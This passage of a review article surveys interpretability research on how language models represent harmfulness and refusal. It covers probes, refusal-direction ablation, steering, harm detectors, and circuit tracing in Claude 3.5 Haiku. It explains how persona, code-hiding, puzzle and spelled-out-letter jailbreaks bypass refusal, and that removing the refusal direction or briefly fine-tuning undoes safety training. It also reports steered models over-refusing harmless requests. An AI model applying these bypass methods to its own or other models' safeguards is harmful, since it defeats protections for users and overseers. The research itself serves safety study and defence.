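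The two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity close to zero through most layers. To check that this wasn't noise, Jiao and Anderson split the pairs for each danger into halves and found a direction from each half. The two halves' directions agreed closely, with a similarity of 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model, so the difference between the dangers is real, at least for these data. A direction for one danger was also worse at picking out the other.

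Jiao and Anderson's pairs for unsafe tool use control the wording better than any of the probe data above. The two records in a pair have identical messages and the same final action by the agent, but one record omits some information from the description of the tool that the agent calls. The direction ranked the unsafe record higher in up to 98% of pairs in general-purpose models. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the direction did no better than chance.

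The signal depends on the combination of edit and action, since the same edit matters for one action and not for another. A list of suspicious words couldn't capture that. The signal may still reflect something narrower than danger, such as an incomplete tool description, since every unsafe record in these pairs has one.

Three safety classifiers also contained this signal internally. Rankings based on it were up to 94% correct, but the classifiers' outputs on the pairs were no better than chance. This resembles an action failure, since the classifiers didn't use the information they contained.

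Jiao and Anderson then trained detectors on six benchmarks. The best one averaged 86.2 out of 100 on a measure that balances missed dangers against false alarms. When they left the tested benchmark out of training, the average fell to 65.7. This was still higher than the best existing classifier's 61.1, but it was another large drop on unfamiliar data.

In an exploratory report on LessWrong, Maruyama and Pace tracked seven categories of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many stages. Using 39 of these copies, they found a direction for each category by comparing activations on that category's harmful prompts with activations on Alpaca instructions. The directions were related but never merged into one. Those for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs stayed close together, while the one for privacy remained the furthest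 from the others.

The categories may differ mainly in topic. Because the harmless prompts for every category were general instructions, the privacy direction combines "about personal data" with "harmful". Separating the two would require harmless questions about privacy. The grouping was also visible before the model had learned anything, which suggests it came partly from shared vocabulary.

An untrained copy of the model is a useful baseline for every probe in this literature. A network with random weights still gives different words different activations, so a probe can sort prompts by vocabulary. On the original prompts, AUROC was about 0.9 at the start of training. When Maruyama and Pace had a model reword the prompts to avoid the training vocabulary, AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8 for early copies and recovered only in later ones.

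They also tried the cleaned requests from *False Sense of Security*. The untrained model could barely rank real harmful requests above cleaned ones, with AUROCs of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, but the ranking improved during training. A trained model's activations therefore distinguish harmful requests from cleaned ones, even though the earlier probes put both on the same side of their threshold. When the harmless requests were paraphrased versions instead, scores were high again for copies of the model from early in training. Paraphrasing only the harmless requests had created a new difference in style that the direction could pick up, which is another reason to doubt the recovery to 96.0%.

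### Crossing topics with tasks

The remedy is to vary each part of a request independently, so that no single cue reveals the answer. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, did this for the harmless distinction between wanting praise and wanting criticism for an object one has made, such as a birdhouse. Each of 60 objects appears with both intents. The final message is identical in the two versions, and only a clause before it shows what the person wants.

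Kwon wrote eight phrasings of each intent, trained a probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A word-counting classifier scored 0.48, no better than guessing. The probe, on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 0.74 at layer 6 and 1.00 at layer 24. It also scored 1.00 on objects absent from training. When Kwon deliberately included telltale words in the clauses, the probe scored 1.00 from the earliest layer tested. A score that starts low and rises in later layers is therefore better evidence of something the model computes than a score that is high from the start.

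Scores fell in a stricter test, where the person never stated the intent and Kwon varied the warmth of the message separately. A probe trained on warm messages scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on neutral ones. Praise versus criticism is also an easier case than harm, because the right label never depends on which object the person made.

The nearest equivalent for harmful requests is a small test in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026). Kwon gave one 1.5-billion-parameter model 24 dual-use requests with a benign purpose, a harmful purpose or none, and could read the purpose from the model's activations with an AUC of 0.76.

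No study here crosses topics with tasks in this way. The crossed experiment that would show what fine-tuning teaches a model could also be used to test probes. With 20 topics and 10 tasks, for example, researchers could train separate probes for topic, task and harmfulness on some of the 200 combinations and test them on the rest. Every topic and every task would have to appear in training, and the prompts would have to avoid fixed templates. Comparing the results with those from a word-counting classifier and from probes on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of each score came from vocabulary.

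Diagonal cases such as the bomb and the smoke alarm would be useful here too. Suppose that a model's activation is just a task vector plus a topic vector. A linear probe with weights w then gives the score

w · (task vector + topic vector) = w · task vector + w · topic vector,

which is a sum of a task score and a topic score, so it must get at least one of the four cells wrong. If a linear probe did get them all right, the activations would have to contain something about the combination itself.

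The same probes could then help to diagnose why the model answers a disguised request. If the topic or task probe fails on the request, the likely cause is a recognition failure. If both succeed but the harmfulness probe fails, a combination failure is more likely. If all three succeed, an action failure is more likely. Failed probes would be weaker evidence than successful ones, because a model can hold information in a form that a linear classifier can't read.

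## What changes when harmfulness or refusal is altered inside the model

Probes can't establish whether a model uses the information they detect, so researchers use steering, which adds or removes a direction in the model's activations while it runs. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran the best-known steering experiment. They subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each of the *template tokens*, the fixed markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the model's reply. Each subtraction gave a candidate direction, and they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

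They repeated this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

Removing this direction worked less well when Meta's Llama 2 7B had its default safety instructions. The altered model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of HarmBench requests without those instructions, but to only 22.6% with them. In that model, at least, something besides this direction contributes to refusal.

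The experiment also doesn't establish what the direction represents. The models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones, so the subtraction can't separate harm from refusal. In the yoga reply, the model may have judged yoga to be dangerous, or the added direction may have made it refuse and it then produced a typical reason. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes only what the direction does, and that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger".

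### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses both and compares activations at two tokens, the last token of the user's instruction and the last template token, just before the reply. Activations at both can reflect the whole request because no part of it comes later. Zhao and colleagues chose these tokens after noticing that models refused far less when the template tokens were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens.

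At each token, they found the centre of two groups of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which centre the mismatched cases tended to be closer to:

| Request | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | refused harmful requests | answered harmless requests |
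| Harmless but refused | answered harmless requests | refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, activations group by whether the request is harmful, and just before the reply, they group by whether the model will refuse it. Subtracting one group's centre from the other's gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, these directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

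Steering with either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. A refusal could therefore mean that the model now represented the request as harmful or only that it had become more likely to refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which these two changes would produce different answers.

### The reply-inversion test

They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Recognising harm now leads to an agreeable word, while "No" resembles a refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* illustrates the results with two requests:

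| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

The harmfulness results are good evidence that this direction does more than make the model likelier to decline. If that were its only effect, adding it would favour "No" in the cake example, but the model answered "Certainly".

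The refusal results are harder to interpret. For harmless requests the answer generally stayed at "No", which Zhao and colleagues take to mean that the model's judgement of harm hadn't changed. But the answer would also stay at "No" if the direction only made that word more likely, whatever happened to the judgement. In the bomb example, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", probably because the direction favours words that often appear in refusals, rather than because the model had come to regard bombs as harmless.

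A reader raised the related objection that "refusal" means declining a request in the steering experiments but answering "No" to a question in this test. A model that says "No" here has answered the question, so the refusal direction may not control refusal at all. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to make refusal-like words more likely, and that whether those words amount to declining depends on the context. They expected that without the instruction to choose between two words, a steered model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still say something like "No". It remains unclear whether models represent the act of declining separately from the words they use for it.

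### Using the harmfulness signal as a detector

If a jailbreak suppresses refusal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact, a detector could use that signal to flag harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard. At each layer, it measures whether the activation at the last instruction token is more similar to the average for harmful instructions or the average for harmless ones, then averages the results over the layers. On persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Alibaba's Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's separately trained safety classifier. The harmfulness signal also changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, which suggests that the training mostly affected the link between recognising harm and refusing.

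Those persuasive prompts were all harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran a harder test with 2,248 reworded requests, both harmful and harmless, on 15 models. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused. The typical results were:

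| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard, original 200 training examples | 23% |
| Latent Guard, 4,000 training examples | 24% |
| Word-counting classifier, same 4,000 examples | 24% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

On this test, Latent Guard did worse than relying on the model's refusals alone. Llama Guard 3 also ranked persuasive prompts more accurately than the original Latent Guard in every model, the reverse of the earlier result.

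The activations may still contain useful information that Latent Guard uses poorly. In all 15 models, a linear probe at the same token ranked persuasive prompts better than a text-only classifier when both were trained on the 4,000 examples.

Although the detector did badly, Mishra and colleagues confirmed the difference between the two tokens with a stricter method. They took pairs of models, A and B, and used only requests that one refused and the other answered. Let p(A) be the probability that A's harm score is higher for a request that A refused than for one it answered, and let p(B) be the same for B. Their measure is

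p(A) + p(B) − 1.

If A and B give each request the same score, the ranking is as wrong for B as it is right for A, so p(B) = 1 − p(A) and the measure is 0. The measure is positive when each model's score follows its own refusals. Latent Guard gave 0.04 at the last instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token, compared with about 0.45 for a model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

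The signal at the end of the instruction is therefore largely independent of the model's decision, as Zhao and colleagues found, but it may still be an inaccurate measure of harm. Moving Latent Guard to the last template token raised its catch rate to 44%, but at that position it mostly reflected whether the model was inclined to refuse, so it would be little use against a request the model was fully willing to answer.

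### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a question lacks essential details or a text-only model is asked for a drawing. If a direction represented only declining, it should be the same in all these cases. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* by finding a direction separately for each of 11 kinds of refusal.

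In Gemma-2-9B-IT, the directions for two different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for refusing hate speech and refusing to help with crimes were much closer, at 0.92. A general safety direction and the direction for incomplete requests had a similarity of only 0.13.

Despite these differences, steering with any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often Gemma refused. The test used 100 prompts that deserved a refusal and 100 that didn't, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. Every direction raised refusals to at least 92% in both groups. The directions differed mainly in the reasons Gemma gave. One made it stress that it wasn't human, while another produced short expressions of confusion.

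The directions have similar effects partly because, at high strengths, the model refuses nearly everything, so they can't differ much. At lower strengths, the safety directions raised refusals faster than the others. An older Qwen model was also an exception, where the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect.

Removing directions produced larger differences. In Gemma, removing a direction built from one kind of refusal stopped at most 14.1% of refusals across a mixed set of prompts, while removing the best direction built from several kinds stopped 81.1%. The simplest way of mixing the kinds averaged only 45.8% over five random selections of prompts, so the result depends heavily on which examples are used to build the direction.

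In another test, removing one safety direction from Gemma ended all its refusals to produce hate speech or help with crimes, but the model still refused 34–45% of prompts that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. This result is hard to reconcile with the weak effects of single safety directions in the first test. It is still relevant to the question Arditi and colleagues left open, because removing a general direction for declining should have affected all these refusals equally. Their "refusal direction" probably carries some information about the reason for refusing.

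To check whether that information was about the topic, Joad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the 32 prompts behind a direction so that each kept its topic but invited a different kind of refusal. They then rebuilt the direction from the rewritten prompts and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful prompts. When the rewriting turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, refusals that cited its abilities or its nature as an AI rose from 6 to 26 of the 50. Asked about human taxidermy, the unsteered model called it illegal, while the steered model explained that an AI can't act in the physical world.

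The other five rewrites had much less effect. Three were meant to produce safety refusals and raised them from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two had no measurable effect. The starting figures also come from the unsteered model, so the test doesn't show how much steering with the original direction would have changed the reasons. Still, the taxidermy result is hard to explain if the directions represent only topics, because the rewrites kept the topic and changed what the user was asking for, which is usually the task.

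### Recognising harm without refusing

Several studies from 2026 look for the point at which a model registers harm but fails to act on it. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) distinguish a recognition axis, for registering harm, from an execution axis, for acting on it. The recognition axis is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts when the components that contribute most to refusal are switched off. To find the execution axis, they measured how those components change the activations on harmful prompts and subtracted the change on harmless ones. This is an interaction, like the one for bombs and candles, and it isolates what the components do only when a prompt is harmful.

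The two axes point in nearly opposite directions in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9. In the deep layers, they are about as unrelated as two random directions.

To test whether recognition leads to refusal, Wu and colleagues steered three models along the recognition axis on 100 prompts that could have an innocent or a sinister meaning:

| Model | Prompts interpreted harmfully | Share of those refused |
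|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Wu and colleagues concentrate on Llama, which usually wrote something dark and added a warning. They interpret this as the model recognizing harm without acting on it. But half the prompts asked for a story or description, and a model usually shouldn't refuse to write a grim story. Llama did refuse their examples of instructional prompts, such as how to silence someone noisy. In Mistral and Qwen, recognition almost always triggered refusal, which contradicts Wu and colleagues' general claim that changing one axis doesn't activate the other. The harmfulness and refusal signals can be different directions and still be closely linked.

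Stronger evidence of a broken link comes from models that skip some of their layers to save computation. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested one such model, FlexiDepth, which is based on Llama-3-8B. On jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak collection, FlexiDepth gave harmful replies 41.67% of the time, compared with 8.33% for the full model.

Skipping layers could have damaged either the model's recognition of harm or its ability to act on that recognition. By layer 16, a probe could identify harmful requests among new prompts with an AUROC of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful prompts scored as harmful at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Li and Harris then switched a single later layer on or off. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals didn't change.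 A single later layer can therefore determine whether recognised harm leads to refusal, but it rarely does.

Running all the skipped layers only while FlexiDepth read the prompt cut harmful replies to 9.6%, compared with 36.4% when the layers ran only while it wrote the reply. Most of the damage to refusal therefore happened before the first word of the answer. Restoring the layers only for reading also raised refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 12.0% to 27.6%.

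### Training the two signals together

If jailbreaks work by separating recognition from refusal, training might bring them back together. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, first measured both signals in Llama 3.1 8B during three kinds of successful jailbreak:

| Jailbreak | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | present | suppressed |
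| Rewriting the request repeatedly | suppressed | present |
| Hiding the request in code | suppressed | suppressed |

The persona jailbreak looks like an action failure. With code, the model doesn't detect the harm, so the failure must be in recognition or combination. The rewriting attack is puzzling because the model complied even though the refusal direction was active, which shouldn't happen if this direction alone controls refusal.

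The harmfulness signal then reappeared while the model wrote its answer, strongly for the persona and rewriting attacks but weakly for code. A model can apparently fail to detect the harm in a request and then detect it in its own reply, after it has started to comply.

HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues propose, therefore works on both the prompt and the reply. Let h be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last instruction token and the harmfulness direction, r the similarity between the activation at the last template token and the refusal direction, and m a target level. The main training loss is

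- for a harmful prompt: max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)
- for a harmless prompt: max(0, h) + max(0, r).

The loss is zero when both signals reach m on harmful prompts and neither is positive on harmless ones. A matching loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. The method also includes ordinary refusal training and a penalty for changing the model's replies to harmless requests. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with attack success averaged over four kinds of jailbreak:

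| Model | Attack success | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |

HARC did better on both measures, which is unusual for safety training. It is less clear whether linking the signals caused the improvement. The loss adds separate terms for h and r, so it rewards a model for raising both on harmful prompts but doesn't require one to cause the other. The ordinary fine-tuning also had no penalty for changing harmless replies, which could account for some of the difference in over-refusal.

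HARC reduced the success rate of harmful requests hidden in code only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues attribute this to the weak harmfulness signal these prompts produce, because HARC strengthens an existing signal rather than creating a new one. Someone who can retrain the model can also undo HARC easily, since fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break it.

### Whether the directions work across languages

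Finding a direction in one language and applying it in another can help show which step fails when a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Welsh.

*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found refusal directions using German, Chinese and Thai prompts. Removing any one of them almost eliminated refusal in every language tested. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the experiment with English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the English or Belarusian direction reduced refusal in all four languages, and removing the Belarusian one raised compliance to 90–97%. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had no measurable effect, even on prompts in the same language.

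This is probably because safety training barely affects the model's behaviour in Bashkir and Tajik. If a model seldom refuses harmful requests in a language, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts contains little refusal signal. The failure of the Bashkir direction is therefore not evidence that refusal in Bashkir has a separate mechanism.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that a model's activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in languages with less training text, even where the model seldom refuses. Adding the harmfulness direction from well-represented languages restored refusal, but more of it had to be added for the less-represented languages.

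The title overstates this result. The harmfulness signal was also smaller in those languages, so recognition may be weaker there even when a probe can detect it. Restoring refusal doesn't prove that the model had recognised the harm, since adding a harmfulness direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. A good test would have to show that the same intervention doesn't make the model refuse harmless requests in the same language.

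*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the same division between recognising harm and refusing in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The harm directions for English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90. But the change in activations during a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a similarity of at most 0.10. The effect of adding the harm direction at a single layer faded before the output, so in this model a recognisable harm signal doesn't reliably produce a refusal.

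Recognition does fail in some languages. *Minionese* (2026) sorted languages into four tiers by how much training text they have. In most tiers, harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart in the activations, and the main problem was that the model didn't use this difference to refuse. In the lowest tier, the ability to tell them apart fell towards chance. Depending on the language, translating a harmful request can therefore prevent the model from recognizing the harm or only from refusing.

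### Separate from refusal, but not clearly from topic

Separating harmfulness from refusal explains how a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. The separation doesn't show that harmfulness is separate from topic, or that the model works out harmfulness by combining a topic with a task. A model could store weapons, fraud and drug offences as unrelated dangers, each with its own link to refusal. Such a model could pass the reply-inversion test and fail to refuse when a jailbreak weakened those links.

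Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the way models represent harmfulness depends partly on topic. Their harmfulness directions varied across risk categories, while their refusal directions were more consistent. If models represented harmfulness entirely apart from topic, we would expect one harmfulness direction to work for every category.

As with the categories that Maruyama and Pace tracked, however, differences in topic could produce some of this variation. Suppose that a model simply adds a topic vector to a single harm vector that is the same for every category. Comparing harmful requests in one category with general harmless ones then gives

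(topic of the category + harm) − average harmless topic = harm + (topic of the category − average harmless topic).

The result differs between categories even though the harm vector is the same for all of them. This variation suggests that harm is not fully separated from topic, but establishing that would still require comparing harmful and harmless requests on the same topic in each category.

Li and Harris ran a small experiment that comes closer to changing the task inside a model. They used two requests for a tutorial about weaknesses in login systems, one for developers to find and repair the weaknesses and one for attackers to exploit them. While the model processed the developer request, they replaced the last token's activation at layer 16 with the one from the attacker request.

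After the activation was copied in, the model began by saying that it couldn't provide tutorials, but went on to outline how *developers* could repair the weaknesses. A random change of the same size didn't produce this partial refusal. The copied activation seems to have pushed the model towards refusing without carrying over the attackers' task.

This is only one example. The rest of the developers' request was unchanged, so the model could recover the original task from the earlier tokens. The copied activation also came from a point where the model had already processed the whole harmful request, so the experiment can't show whether the push towards refusal came from combining "exploit" with "login systems" or from the word "exploit" alone.

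## Tracing how one model combines "make" with "bomb"

Researchers need to follow the steps between the request and the reply to learn whether a refusal comes from a combination of words or from a single alarming one. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes a method of the same name that does this for one prompt at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

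### How circuit tracing works

A language model alternates between attention, which moves information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the neuron layers that has 30 million *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a word, a subject or a kind of request. On any prompt,

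output of the original neurons = contributions of the active features + error.

The error is whatever the substitute fails to reproduce from the original model, and nobody can interpret it. The method copies the original model's attention patterns and holds them fixed rather than replacing attention.

The researchers then pick one word of the reply and work backwards, calculating how much each feature raised or lowered the ones after it. They drop the weak links and group similar features by hand. The resulting diagram, called an *attribution graph*, is a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by steering that model with the same features.

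For some harmless prompts, this method finds separate parts that resemble topic, task and framing. When the prompt asks for the opposite of "small", Haiku answers "large". Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", and Haiku answered "cold". The same swap worked in French and Chinese. Replacing the features for the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. Lindsey and colleagues don't report the equivalent test for refusal, which would swap "make" for "detect".

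### A request that is harmful only in combination

The paper's main refusal example is a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which react to form a toxic gas. Haiku refuses it, but will write an advertisement for either product alone. The request combines two topics instead of a topic and a task, but its harm still depends on the combination.

In the graph, features for the individual words activate features for the dangers of mixing the two chemicals. Those activate general "harmful request" features, which activate refusal features, which make "I" the likely first word of the reply. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed three groups of features in turn:

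| Features suppressed | Haiku's reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Wrote the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Wrote something closer to a public safety notice |
| Conversation between a user and an assistant | Opened with a warning instead of the usual refusal |

Suppressing the "harmful request" features did not remove Haiku's representation of the specific danger, and the reply still reflected it. Representing a mixture as toxic and classifying the request as one to refuse are therefore separate steps in Haiku, at least on this prompt.

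Lindsey and colleagues also looked at connections that don't depend on a particular prompt. One general "harmful request" feature receives input from features for specific harms, such as assassination and blackmail. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text like that in general training data, while the general one responds mostly to users' requests. They suggest that general training teaches the model about many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a shared signal for refusal. If so, general training may already supply some of the combination features that the kernel theory leaves out.

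Across 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly and strongly influenced refusals. These features fell into several groups with different meanings, so a single direction doesn't fully describe the refusal step of the chain.

### When the topic word arrived late

When a user plainly asks how to make a bomb, the model combines the topic and the intent as the two-by-two table would suggest. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activate features for *making* a bomb, which then activate "harmful request" features that lead to a refusal.

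Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a jailbreak that partly worked. The user's message contained the words "tell me how to make" but gave the topic word as a small puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote "bomb", gave one sentence of rough instructions and then refused.

The researchers found no representation of the whole word "bomb" inside Haiku before it began its reply. Haiku had worked out the letters separately and combined them only in its output. It also gave misspellings a probability of about 10%, which would be odd if it already had a representation of the word to copy from.

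Once "bomb" was in the reply, features for bombs and for a request for instructions were active, but the features for making a bomb were not. Two features related to harmful requests responded to the word, but only at about 30% and 10% of their peak levels for the plain question.

Haiku wrote "To make a bomb" largely by copying and following grammar, and the features for making a bomb became active only afterward. They reached about 80% of their level when the question was asked plainly, but the chance of a refusal at the next word was only about 5%, and Haiku finished the sentence before it refused.

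The reply therefore involved all three kinds of failure. Haiku started writing before it had recovered the topic, which is a recognition failure. It then had the topic and the task but not their combination, and finally it had the combination but kept writing.

To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues activated features artificially at the word "bomb" in the reply:

| Feature activated | "Harmful request" features, compared with the plain question | Chance that the next word was "I", as in a refusal |
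|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | negligible |
| Making a bomb, at 10 times its later level | 70% | 85% |
| Bomb, at 50 times | 22% | 6% |

This result is some of the best evidence that Haiku uses the combination of "make" and "bomb". If it only added separate scores for the two words, a large enough increase in the "bomb" score should have triggered a refusal. Lindsey and colleagues tried a range of strengths and several general "bomb" features, but never made refusal the most likely outcome. These strengths are far outside the normal range, though, so Haiku may not have responded to them as it would to a real request.

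### When "make" made no difference

In "Life of an unsuccessful jailbreak", a note on preliminary results in Anthropic's April 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey traced a related prompt in which the user spelled out "bomb" letter by letter and asked how to make one. Haiku refused. Chen and Lindsey had expected the graph to look like the one for the plain question.

The features for "bomb" in Haiku fed directly into "harmful request" features, and Chen and Lindsey found no features specifically for making a bomb. The word "make" contributed only weakly, to one early "harmful request" feature. This suggested that changing the task wouldn't affect the refusal, so they tested it by replacing "make" with "detect". Haiku still refused, saying that it didn't give advice about "creating explosives or weapons", even though the prompt now asked about detecting a bomb.

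Together, the two studies fill in six cells:

| How the message gave the topic | How to make one | How to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Plain word | refused | answered |
| Puzzle | partly answered, then refused | answered |
| Spelled-out letters | refused | refused |

The task determined whether Haiku refused when the prompt used the plain word, but not when it spelled out the letters. With the letters, Haiku over-refused "detect a bomb", just as the additive model does.

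These six outcomes don't prove that Haiku combines the parts, because a sum with a threshold can reproduce them. In one such sum, "make" and "bomb" each add one point, "detect" adds none, spelling out the letters adds one, and the puzzle subtracts one. If a total above 1.5 means refusal, the sum matches all six outcomes, counting the partial answer as an answer. The case for a combination therefore depends on the graphs and the interventions.

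### Where "creating explosives" came from

Haiku could have given the wrong reason because it misread "detect" as "make". To find out, Chen and Lindsey traced the word "creating" in the refusal. According to the graph, the word came from the topic of bombs and the refusal features together. Haiku had already begun a sentence about what it doesn't do, and making explosives is an obvious way to finish it.

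They tested this by strongly suppressing each source:

| Features suppressed | Features for saying "making" | How the sentence continued |
|---|---|---|
| Saying "bomb" | fell to 1% of their original level | identifying or detecting specific people or groups |
| Assistant refusing | fell to zero | bomb detection |

The last row shows that Haiku correctly described the subject as bomb detection when the refusal features were suppressed. The information was therefore available but hadn't prevented the refusal, which is closer to a combination failure than to a recognition failure. The result also shows that the reason a model gives for refusing can be a poor guide to how it read the request.

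The graph doesn't explain why Haiku refused. One "bomb" feature seemed to promote several "harmful request" features, but it was more active for the plain question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answered, so it can't have caused the refusal by itself. When Chen and Lindsey set it aside and traced the early "harmful request" features further back, they mostly reached error terms.

They speculate that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence. If they are right, Haiku may have been reacting to the spelling as well as the topic. Spelling out "candle" and asking how to make one would test this. If Haiku refused that too, the spelling alone would be enough to cause a refusal. If it answered, the original refusal would depend on the topic, perhaps together with the spelling, but not on the task.

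### How far to trust the graphs

These findings come from a handful of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Changing one word of the puzzle also made Haiku likely to refuse at a point where it had usually carried on.

The feature names are another weak point because the argument depends on telling "bomb" from "making a bomb". Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. Judging by their published examples, some features in the April graph seemed to be about making bombs, but Chen and Lindsey found that the examples were too narrow. One of these features reached 113.5% of its highest published level on a question about the slang meaning of "bomb", but only 89.3% on "How to make a bomb". A "harmful request" feature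 was about as active for a question about what a notorious bomb-making manual contains (78.2%) as for a question about how to make a bomb (78.8%), although the tasks differ.

This problem affects the March result less, because the evidence doesn't depend on what we call the features. The "making a bomb" features were active in the plain question and inactive when "bomb" first appeared in the jailbreak reply, and activating one of them caused a refusal.

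Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of how similar features can differ in their effects. Two features appeared to represent "green", and both were active when a prompt asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other had no effect because it was mainly involved in writing colour codes. Claude Opus 4.7 was not much better than chance at picking out the feature that mattered from a group of similar features when it saw only the texts that activated each one. It did somewhat better when it also saw which later features each one influenced.

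In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the hand labelling with an automatic system. It groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then writes and scores a description of each group. The researchers used the system to find groups of features responsible for a harmful-advice jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. Automatic labels are more consistent than ad hoc ones, though they could still be wrong.

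### Combinations that form in attention

Attribution graphs can also miss a combination that forms in attention, because the method holds attention fixed. In the partly successful jailbreak, Haiku usually began to refuse at the start of a new sentence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for a new sentence, Haiku refused directly if they froze attention but continued with the instructions if they let attention change too. The outcome therefore depended on a part of the mechanism that the graph had left out.

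The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examines attention directly. The researchers gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, each first alone and then after a statement that the user planned to do something harmful. With the statement added, accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, about chance.

Haiku still distinguished the right answer internally, as a feature for correct answers was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. But the attention heads that normally carry the right answer forward attended to it less, because a feature linked to refusing and offering an alternative interacted with features for harmful phrases. Suppressing the refusal feature alone restored accuracy to 93%.

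An attention score comes from multiplying two sets of numbers, one for the token that receives information and one for the token that might supply it. Attention can therefore respond to a pair of features in a way that a sum of separate scores for each feature cannot. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in the jailbreak, attention also failed to combine the bomb features with the request for instructions.

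### Circuits for refusal in other models

Work from 2026 mostly uses small open models, and its findings on what starts a refusal are mixed. In Gemma-2-9B, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that the early features most closely associated with one part of the refusal direction included "step-by-step guides" and "chemical reactions". By a late layer, the leading features were apologies and safety warnings. The early features look like a task and a topic, but finding both in the same list doesn't show that the model combines them.

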